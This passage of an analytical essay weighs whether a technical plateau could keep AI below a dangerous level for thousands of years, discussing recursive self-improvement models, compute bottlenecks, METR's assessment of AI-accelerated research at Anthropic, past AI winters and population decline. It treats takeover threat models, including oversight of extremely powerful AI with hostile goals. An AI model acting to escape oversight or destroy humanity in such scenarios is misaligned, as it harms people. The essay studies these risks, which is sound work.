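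OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of Naam's main sources, describes performance as a "jagged frontier". Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If a horizon of 12 minutes describes the same agents, they must fail a fair number of very short tasks while completing nearly half of some much longer ones. A single horizon figure doesn't show this variation. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* had already called the premise of METR's graph flawed. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold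 difference in horizon may reflect a large or small difference in ability.

METR's update supports part of the sceptics' case. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such work is hard to check automatically, which limits reinforcement learning, but the weakness doesn't look permanent. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

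Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason to expect human-level AI to arrive later than the benchmark trends suggest. Performance inside OpenAI was still improving, though more slowly than forecast, so the comparison isn't evidence of a ceiling.

### One method or every method

If language models never acquire good judgement or the ability to learn on the job, as critics predict, that would protect humanity only if AI needed those abilities to be dangerous. It may not need good judgement of its own, because people who misuse it can supply theirs.

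For AI to stall for good, it would also have to be true that no other kind of AI could ever have the missing ability, and most of the critics think another kind could. Lake and colleagues described the missing parts so that engineers could build them. Marcus has a hybrid design in mind, and LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops models of the world. The human brain has these abilities, so they are physically possible, and once researchers identify what is missing, they know where to look.

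The time needed to find a better method is uncertain. Companies had little reason to put most of their money into alternatives while language models kept improving, but a stall would give them a reason to do so. Whoever found a better method could run it in the data centres already built for language models, so progress might be faster after a stall than before it.

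## Would AI that does AI research break through a stall?

If language models stalled, researchers would look for a better method, and AI could do much of that research. Cappelen and colleagues raise this possibility as their first challenge to the technical plateau. They call it recursive self-improvement because each improvement makes AI a better researcher, which speeds up the next improvement. They think this could produce exponential growth in intelligence.

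They add that machine-learning researchers are already trying to bring it about. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown reportedly called it his company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. The blogger Noah Smith mentions the remark in his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay in which Naam doubts that the process will run away.

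The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the mid-1960s imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good's argument has a gap, because each machine might improve on the last by less, and the improvements might never add up to much. Chalmers filled the gap by assuming that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, a premise he called the proportionality thesis. If a designer that is 10 per cent better always produces a successor that is at least 10 per cent better again, the gains never shrink. As evidence, Chalmers suggested that Alan Turing's ability to design things was only a little greater than an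 average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model shows how much depends on this premise. Let I be all the research on AI done so far, and let A be the ability of AI to do more of it:

A = Iʳ

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Doubling the accumulated research doubles AI's ability if r is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if r is 0.5. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that the accumulated research, I, grows at a rate equal to AI's ability, A. Both start at 1, and one unit of time is how long it would take to double the accumulated research at the starting pace.

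| r | How ability grows | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Explosively | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Exponentially | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | In a straight line | 18 | 198 |
| 0.25 | More and more slowly | 1,332 | 1.3 million |

When r is 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t)², which becomes infinite at t = 1. Real ability could not become infinite, but it would grow extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it. When r is 1, ability grows by the same percentage in each unit of time, as Chalmers's premise implies. When r is 0.5, the solution is A = 1 + t/2. Ability then rises by the same amount in each unit of time, because the researchers improve just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

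Diminishing returns slow progress without capping it, even when r is 0.25, so a technical plateau in the strict sense also needs a hard limit. Very poor returns could still protect people for a long time. If one unit of time is a year and r is 0.25, ability grows only about 13-fold in 3,000 years, so humanity would be safe for that long if the dangerous level were twenty times the starting ability. But this assumes that nobody adds hardware or human researchers in that time.

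### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

His first is that such fast growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs correspondingly strong evidence. Something that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Rapid growth also tends to end. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

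Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports the same pattern in computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so companies kept up the pace by putting far more people and money into the research. Thorstad allows that AI researchers might cope better than people with the growing mass of knowledge, but they too would be left with the harder ideas.

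The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity may all be hard to speed up. The fourth reason is that growth eventually reaches physical limits, including limits on the size of transistors and the heat they give off.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds hard to believe.

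This last argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic: gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Abilities may have no single natural scale, so the useful measure here is how much research an AI system gets done, which chess ratings don't show.

Thorstad is more convincing about Chalmers's evidence. The example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

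But Thorstad argues for a slow rise and doesn't claim to have found a ceiling. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. How much his argument helps a defender of the plateau therefore depends on how capable AI must be to threaten humanity. He thinks that without an intelligence explosion it is hard to show that AI could destroy humanity, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. If he is right, the dangerous level may be far above the human one, and diminishing returns could keep AI from reaching it for a very long time. But if large numbers of human-level systems would be dangerous enough, his argument helps the defender little.

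### Can better researchers outrun harder problems?

Tom Davidson, who has studied this question at Open Philanthropy and Forethought, uses models in which ideas become harder to find, as Thorstad acknowledges. In these models, the outcome depends on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery.

The chip finding that Thorstad cites against an explosion is compatible with one. In 43 years, the number of transistors doubled 21 or 22 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. If accumulated research grew about as fast as yearly effort, each doubling of accumulated research produced roughly five doublings of transistors. So if AI's ability to do research were proportional to the number of transistors, r would be about 5, which is well into the explosive range.

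r would stay above 1 as long as 37 times as many transistors more than doubled the research AI could do. A single system might not become twice as good on 37 times the hardware, but that hardware could run 37 copies of it, and 37 researchers can usually do more than twice the work of one. The obstacles to an explosion through hardware are the years needed to build factories and the physical limits of present chips. Most of the argument since has therefore been about software, which needs no factories.

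### Would scarce compute stop a software loop?

Daniel Eth and Davidson's 2025 Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that AI might set off a feedback loop by improving software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Critics, including several researchers connected with Epoch AI, replied that AI researchers learn by running experiments, which take compute. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments.

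How much waiting matters depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which labour and compute matter equally:

pace of research = √(labour × compute)

With compute fixed, nine times the labour makes research three times faster. In the model above, the speed of research would then be proportional to the square root of A, and r would have to exceed 2 for an explosion. Fixed compute slows the loop but doesn't cap its speed.

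A tighter bottleneck would do so. Suppose instead that

pace of research = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)

If compute stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2, even with infinitely many AI researchers. A software explosion would then be impossible.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested which kind of formula fits real companies, using data on research staff and compute at four leading AI developers. In their first analysis, labour could replace compute fairly easily. When they accounted for experiments on the newest models needing more compute as those models grow, labour could hardly replace compute at all. Davidson has argued that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and that better researchers would choose more informative ones. Both points are reasonable, but they matter less if small experiments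 are a poor guide to how large models behave.

Even the tight bottleneck is not evidence for a permanent ceiling. Research would settle at twice its original pace and continue indefinitely, so accumulated research and ability would both keep growing, though without an explosion.

### What METR found at Anthropic

By 2026 there was some direct evidence about AI's contribution to research. From August to October, a small team from METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure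 near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

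Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Including scores for unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training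 without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures of performance, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the assessment's most important finding for the dispute about compute, but readers have to accept METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

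Anthropic also has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that it is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from extra compute or other inputs. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, it put the speed-up just below two and conceded that it might already be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

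In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds little to METR's evidence about what AI had already done.

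### How large is AI's contribution?

The published figures vary widely because they measure different things. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but under standard economic assumptions he inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls in October that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work.

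Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much more research labour the doubling in overall progress would require. If better algorithms and more training compute each used to provide half of progress, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). By her square-root formula, that takes nine times as much research labour. Because the uncertainty is large, she gives a range of four to nine times. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks AI may now have to multiply labour about tenfold to keep progress at the doubled rate.

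| What sped up at Anthropic | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Anthropic's figures |
| Employees' own work | 12 times | Informal staff polls |
| Research labour | About 10 times | Cotra's inference |
| Progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | METR's assessment |

The figures in the table roughly agree, but the polls are weak evidence and Cotra's result depends heavily on her formula. The gap between the third and fourth rows matters most for the feedback loop. If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour only doubled the pace of progress, so scarce compute and harder problems offset most of the increase.

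Cotra nevertheless thinks the acceleration could compound very rapidly, and writes that on a naive extrapolation it would lead to superintelligence within a year. One year of data from one company can't establish that. The doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a single step up to a new, steady rate, and the two look much the same at first. The best way to tell them apart will be to see whether the speed-up keeps growing when the supply of compute grows no faster than before.

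Automation is also far from complete at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* showed that its agents do well on some research tasks and fail most of the time on others.

### Naam's doubts

Ramez Naam thinks the loop is still far too weak for an explosion. He estimates it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He argues that impressive measures of AI's work translate into much smaller research gains, that progress gets harder as it goes on, and that companies need exponentially growing resources to maintain their pace. Better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

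Naam published this in September, before METR's assessment, and argued in part that nobody could see signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens that point but doesn't refute his conclusion, because a loop can double the rate of progress and still need people to keep adding chips and researchers to sustain that rate. Cotra's calculation gives him some support, because it implies that AI's contribution to labour must keep rising for progress to stay at its new rate. But Naam's estimate depends on uncertain data, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

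In the simple model, Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of very roughly 0.1 to 0.2. With a fixed number of machines and no help from people, ability would then grow between twofold and sevenfold in 3,000 units of time. This is about as close as diminishing returns come to producing a technical plateau. But it assumes that nobody adds hardware for thousands of years, which Naam doesn't predict. He expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Smith is undecided about the explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way.

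### A faster route to the same limit

Suppose AI's ability has a hard limit at ten times its present level. In the simple model, AI reaches this limit after 0.7 units of time if r is 2, and after 18 if r is 0.5. The feedback loop affects only how soon AI reaches the limit. Anthropic's rapid progress in 2026 therefore can't show whether the limit is above or below the level at which AI threatens humanity. METR's evidence also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and its view on bottlenecks extends only a year ahead.

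Whether AI could break through a stall depends on what caused it. If researchers were missing an idea, AI could test many more candidates than people could. If compute were too expensive, AI could look for algorithms that use less of it or help design better chips. It couldn't overcome a limit set by the laws of physics, and it might not help much if every promising idea needed a huge, slow experiment.

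AI that does AI research is much more likely to end a stall if a workable design exists but nobody has found it than if no such design exists. Millions of AI researchers might find a design that human researchers wouldn't have found in three thousand years. AI wouldn't have to improve any further for this to happen, because the models that already help with research would still be available after a stall. If no workable design exists, more researchers would only establish that sooner.

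## Could a stall last for thousands of years?

If a workable design for dangerous AI exists, people and machines will have a very long time to find it. That is the idea behind the reply by Cappelen and colleagues that poor planning and scarce text may matter more over decades than over millennia. They make the point in one cautious sentence. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. A technical plateau has to keep AI below the dangerous level for a few thousand years.
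2. The barriers that people usually cite, such as poor planning and scarce text, are problems with present methods.
3. If AI research continues, someone will probably find a way past such problems within a few centuries.
4. AI research will continue.
5. So these barriers will probably delay dangerous AI without preventing it.

The first step is true by definition. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* adds that both premises of the argument for AI risk are therefore claims about the next few thousand years. That makes the first premise much easier to satisfy, because a single breakthrough at any point in about thirty centuries would end a plateau.

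The second step is right about its two examples, since people can plan and can learn from little text. No proposed impossibility proof establishes a deeper barrier, so the argument depends mainly on its third and fourth steps.

### Hard barriers and impossible ones

For well over a thousand years, alchemists tried to turn other metals into gold. No chemical process can do this, but in 1980 physicists at Berkeley used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold. Inventors also spent centuries trying to build perpetual-motion machines, which would do work for ever without fuel. Such machines are impossible because they would break the law of conservation of energy.

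Both goals had similar long records of failure, and only a physical theory showed which one was impossible. No such theory rules out dangerous AI. The example of gold also gives some support to the case for a plateau, since it shows that a goal can stay out of reach for a millennium when people lack the necessary science. But modern laboratories get much more done in a century than a few alchemists working in secret did.

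### How long would a hard barrier hold?

Suppose that in each century people have the same chance, p, of getting past a barrier. The probability that it still holds after n centuries is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of passing the barrier per century | Holds for 100 years | Holds for 1,000 years | Holds for 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
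| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| Either 10% or 0.1%, equally likely | 95% | 67% | 51% |

The first two rows support Cappelen and colleagues. A barrier that will very probably last a century has little chance of lasting thirty.

The last row shows the main weakness of their argument. If p is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, its average is about 5 per cent. Using only that average gives a 21 per cent probability that the barrier holds for 3,000 years, but the correct figure is 51 per cent. The barrier almost certainly fails if p is 10 per cent and almost certainly holds if p is 0.1 per cent, so the probability that it holds is close to the 50 per cent chance that p is the lower value. In this model, uncertainty about p always makes a permanent barrier more likely than it would be if p were known to equal its average.

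However long the horizon, the chance of a plateau also can't fall below the chance that the barrier is impassable. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of that, and otherwise expects p to be 10 per cent, should give the barrier a 9 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years and at least a 5 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

In their discussion of oversight, Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks of disaster add up over thousands of years, provided that the risks are not perfectly correlated. But the chances of passing a single barrier in different centuries are highly correlated, because the barrier is the same each time. If no one solves the problem for ten centuries, it is probably harder than people first thought.

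Still, a defender of the plateau needs a reason to take very low values of p seriously. If p were 0.1 per cent per century and effort stayed constant, a breakthrough would take about 100,000 years on average. That is an extraordinary level of difficulty to assume in a field about seventy years old. The chance per century could also rise as researchers gain better instruments, faster computers and AI assistants, or fall as they use up the promising ideas.

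### Bostrom's conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) defends a much more general version of the third step. Its "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. "Possible" here means consistent with the laws of physics and the materials available. On this view, the order in which research is funded affects when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. General progress may eventually make even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

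Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort ever produces it, which would be a technical plateau. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. That might be a cultural plateau, if they deliberately left the technology alone.

He uses similar reasoning to argue that human technology as a whole is unlikely to level off for good before it radically changes the human condition. To cause such a stall, he argues, a problem would have to be one that people couldn't break into steps and solve one at a time, even over a long series of steps. His example is an enormously complex system that fails if any part is wrong, and that engineers can't develop by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts.

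AI doesn't look like such a system. Training is a form of trial and error, developers try out ideas on small models before building large ones, and networks usually still work after losing some of their parameters. A future design might be less forgiving, but someone would have to explain why every workable design must be.

Two parts of Bostrom's argument don't carry over to the technical plateau. He points out that a barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike, since any of them could transform human life. A technical plateau has to block only AI, though it must block every kind of AI. Bostrom also sets timescales aside, so he treats a very long series of feasible steps as only a delay, whereas the plateau needs to last just a few thousand years. If dangerous AI required a hundred discoveries, each depending on the last and taking fifty years, it would take 5,000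 years to develop, and humanity would be safe for that whole period even though every step was possible. Nobody has evidence that the series is that long, but the conjecture doesn't rule it out.

### What ended the AI winter

AI research has stalled before. Critch and Krueger's 2020 paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* uses the common term "AI winter" for a period of reduced funding and interest. Popular histories describe two such periods, one in the 1970s and one after the 1980s.

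The first AI winter may be a myth. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s, despite prominent critics. Haigh's lecture slides show that one professional group for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of a damning British government report, and 3,500 in 1978.

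The second AI winter was real. Governments had paid for a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Haigh writes in a later column for Communications of the ACM that a two-decade slump began when the boom collapsed. As researchers lost faith in the dominant approaches, the field became more open to new ideas, according to the summary of another of his columns in the same magazine.

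Neural networks brought the field out of the slump. Researchers had known about them for decades, but they became far more useful once fast graphics chips and huge collections of labelled photographs were available. The chips came from the video-game industry and many of the photographs from the public web. General progress had therefore made a neglected method practical, which largely fits Bostrom's conjecture.

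Two decades is less than 1 per cent of 3,000 years, and the slump affected funding and one family of methods more than the science as a whole. It is a good precedent for a temporary stall, but a single recovery in a young field is weak evidence about the next 3,000 years. Forecasts of stalls can also fail as badly as forecasts of breakthroughs. Critch and Krueger mention a prediction that another AI winter would arrive in the 2010s, which turned out to be one of the field's best decades.

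### Technologies that stopped improving

Some technologies have almost stopped improving on a measure that once seemed central to them. One example is a processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it completes each second. The first IBM personal computer, sold in 1981, ran at 4.77 million cycles a second, and by late 2004 Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion, about 800 times as fast. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chips could briefly reach about 6.2 billion, only about 1.6 times as fast as the Pentium 4.

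Heat was the main obstacle to higher speeds. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much as they shrank transistors, so faster chips produced more heat than a cheap fan could remove. Manufacturers stopped where they did because of the cost of better cooling. Enthusiasts who cool their chips with liquid nitrogen or helium can run them much faster.

But buyers wanted more computing power, and manufacturers provided it by making processors do many things at once. An H100 AI chip runs at less than 2 billion cycles a second, about half the speed of that Pentium 4, yet it can do tens of thousands of times as many operations per second. A forecaster who watched only clock speed would have correctly predicted a plateau in 2004 but failed to foresee the hardware behind modern AI.

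Airliner speed is a better precedent for a lasting stall. Passenger jets have cruised at roughly 900 kilometres an hour since the late 1950s. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so faster flight takes much more fuel, and few passengers will pay for it. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. No other technology carries people across the Atlantic faster, though video calls sometimes replace the trip.

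But physics didn't prevent faster airliners. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the speed of ordinary jets from 1976 to 2003, before cost and weak demand helped end the service. A technical plateau would require that nobody ever builds the AI equivalent of Concorde, because even an unprofitable system that runs for a few years could be dangerous. Demand for more capable AI also seems unlikely to disappear, since a better system is useful in almost every kind of work, including war.

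### What if research ends?

Bostrom's conjecture has a condition, that research doesn't effectively cease, and the argument's fourth step assumes the same thing. A shrinking population might break that condition. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the idea that people discover new ideas, so more people discover more of them. In his simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population. If knowledge now grows at a rate g and the population shrinks at a rate h, knowledge approaches a fixed limit:

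final knowledge = present knowledge × e^(g/h)

In Jones's model, if the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year and knowledge initially grows by 1 per cent a year, knowledge never exceeds about 2.7 times its present level. If new ideas also become harder to find, living standards end up only 60 to 90 per cent above today's. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". A small but stable population would avoid it, because even a few people would keep adding ideas, and knowledge would grow slowly without limit.

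A shrinking population has this effect because it limits how much research people can ever do. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year for ever, everyone from now on will live only as many years in total as today's population would live in a century at constant size. Suppose a century of research at today's scale has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a barrier, and the chance in any year shrinks in proportion to the population. The barrier would then have a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever. With a constant population, it would have only a 4 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years.

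The premise about population is becoming more plausible. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), estimate that births worldwide have probably fallen below the level that keeps the population stable. They found that 219 countries each had their own downward trend, and none of these trends was levelling off.

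Low birth rates haven't obviously hurt the economy yet. Annual births fell from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026). It summarises work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and their co-authors, who found that this decline raised output per working-age adult and didn't harm total output. But the world's population was still growing throughout that period. Some of their evidence also comes from comparing local labour markets in the United States. A town with few children can use ideas from anywhere, so such comparisons can't show what would happen if the whole world produced fewer ideas.

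In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, the economist Robin Hanson assumes that the world economy doubles every 24 years until the population peaks in about 30 years, and then halves every 60 years. On those assumptions, the world will get only about 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, followed by a pause that might last many centuries. A faster decline reduces the figure to 58 years, and a slower one raises it to 92. Hanson thinks it will be quite a challenge to reach human-level AI before the pause.

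Robin Hanson writes in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that innovation in a shrinking economy "grinds to a halt". A reader objected that it would only slow down. That is true in any particular year, but as Hanson says, if the decline never ends, all future innovation adds up to a finite amount. He adds that a shrinking economy loses economies of scale. That would hit chip-making especially hard, since a leading chip factory costs many billions of dollars and must sell huge volumes to pay for itself.

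A shrinking population is the most plausible route to a very long stall, but it has two serious problems as a way for humanity to survive. First, a population of 8 billion that shrinks by 1 per cent a year falls to a single person in about 2,300 years, so a decline long enough to end research for good would also end humanity. Second, if the population settles at a billion instead, research continues and the stall could end at any time. If a barrier has a 10 per cent chance of being overcome per century at today's population, and that chance falls in proportion to the population, the barrier has about a 67 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years with a billion people, compared with 4 per cent with 8 billion.

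Second, the number of researchers doesn't have to follow the population. Only about one person in a thousand now does research, so that share could grow tenfold, which would offset a population decline of 1 per cent a year for about 230 years. Jones doubts that education could compensate in the end. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that one very well-educated person could hardly replace a billion people, some of whom would be Einsteins. Both he and Hanson acknowledge that AI might compensate. AI would therefore have to stall before it could replace most of the missing researchers, and models already do some of their work.

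Civilisation could also collapse. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but can never recover from, and every known collapse has been local. He also considers repeated collapses and recoveries. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough, the series will almost certainly end eventually. But if each cycle took a thousand years, only three would fit into 3,000 years, so dangerous AI might not arrive in that time.

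In one historical case, which Jones mentions, Tasmania's stock of technology shrank over thousands of years. The economist Michael Kremer, who drew attention to the case, thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. Tasmania's people were few and isolated. A global collapse severe enough to cause a similar decline might count as near-extinction, and so as a failure to survive, even if AI didn't cause it.

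The third possibility is that dangerous AI always costs too much. A growing economy eventually makes almost any fixed price affordable. At 1 per cent a year, world output would grow a hundredfold in about 460 years. Dangerous AI would stay unaffordable only if the economy stopped growing or the laws of physics made the cost astronomical.

Only the last of these is a scientific barrier. Falling birth rates or a collapse could keep dangerous AI from arriving by removing the scientists or their laboratories. If the population recovered, dangerous AI would be no harder to build than before.

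### Is a few thousand years the wrong horizon?

One could object that it is unreasonable to demand a forecast of technology in the year 5000, since nobody can make one. Bostrom replies to this kind of doubt with the example of a traveller. It may be hard to say where she will be after an hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. Similarly, people could reasonably expect a problem to be solved within a thousand years without knowing in which decade. The reply works only if the traveller is on a road that leads to her destination, and a defender of the plateau denies that AI development is on such a road.

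A better objection is that the conclusion depends on the time horizon. A barrier with a 10 per cent chance of falling each century has a 90 per cent chance of protecting everyone now alive for the next hundred years. Many people who expect AI to plateau mean only that it won't threaten them or their grandchildren, and the reply about millennia doesn't address that claim. To address it, Cappelen and colleagues need evidence that AI is advancing quickly now.

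The long horizon makes every other survival story less plausible too. Cappelen and colleagues write that no lesson learned from an accident has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years, which counts against a lasting ban. So if the plateau looks weak over thirty centuries, that doesn't show it is weaker than a ban or permanent oversight. The long horizon still matters, because anyone who cares whether humanity survives beyond this century has to ask what happens after a stall ends.

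### What a fifty-year stall would achieve

If AI stalled for fifty years, many people alive today would never face extremely powerful AI. Governments would also have time to agree on rules, and researchers would have time to learn how existing models work. But Cappelen and colleagues point out in a footnote that advanced AI might also reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics, so a delay would leave people exposed to those threats for longer.

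Fifty years of safety research might achieve less than expected. Researchers could study only the systems that existed during the stall, and Critch and Krueger warn that a safety technique that works on present AI but fails on more powerful AI can create a false sense of security. Money and interest might also decline, as they did in the last AI winter, and safety research would probably lose funding along with the rest of the field. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, so progress could be very fast once someone got past the barrier.

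We would also learn little from the stall about whether it was permanent. Suppose again that the chance of passing the barrier is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent per century. After fifty years without success, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. After a thousand years, it would still be only 74 per cent.

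## How likely is a technical plateau, and how much would it lower the risk?

Cappelen and colleagues end their paper with a calculation that shows how much a technical plateau would lower the risk. They treat the four survival stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese. AI destroys humanity only if no scientific barrier stops it, no ban holds, alignment fails and oversight fails too. Multiplying the chances of these four failures gives the probability of destruction. Each chance is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the figure for oversight applies to a world that already contains extremely powerful AI with hostile goals.

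The paper gives five sample profiles. In the table, the chances of a plateau and of destruction come from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Profile | Chance of a technical plateau | Chance that the other three stories fail | Chance of destruction | Chance of destruction if a plateau were 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
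| Pessimist | 10% | 72.9% | 65.6% | 7.3% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 24% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 50.4% | 47.9% | 5% |

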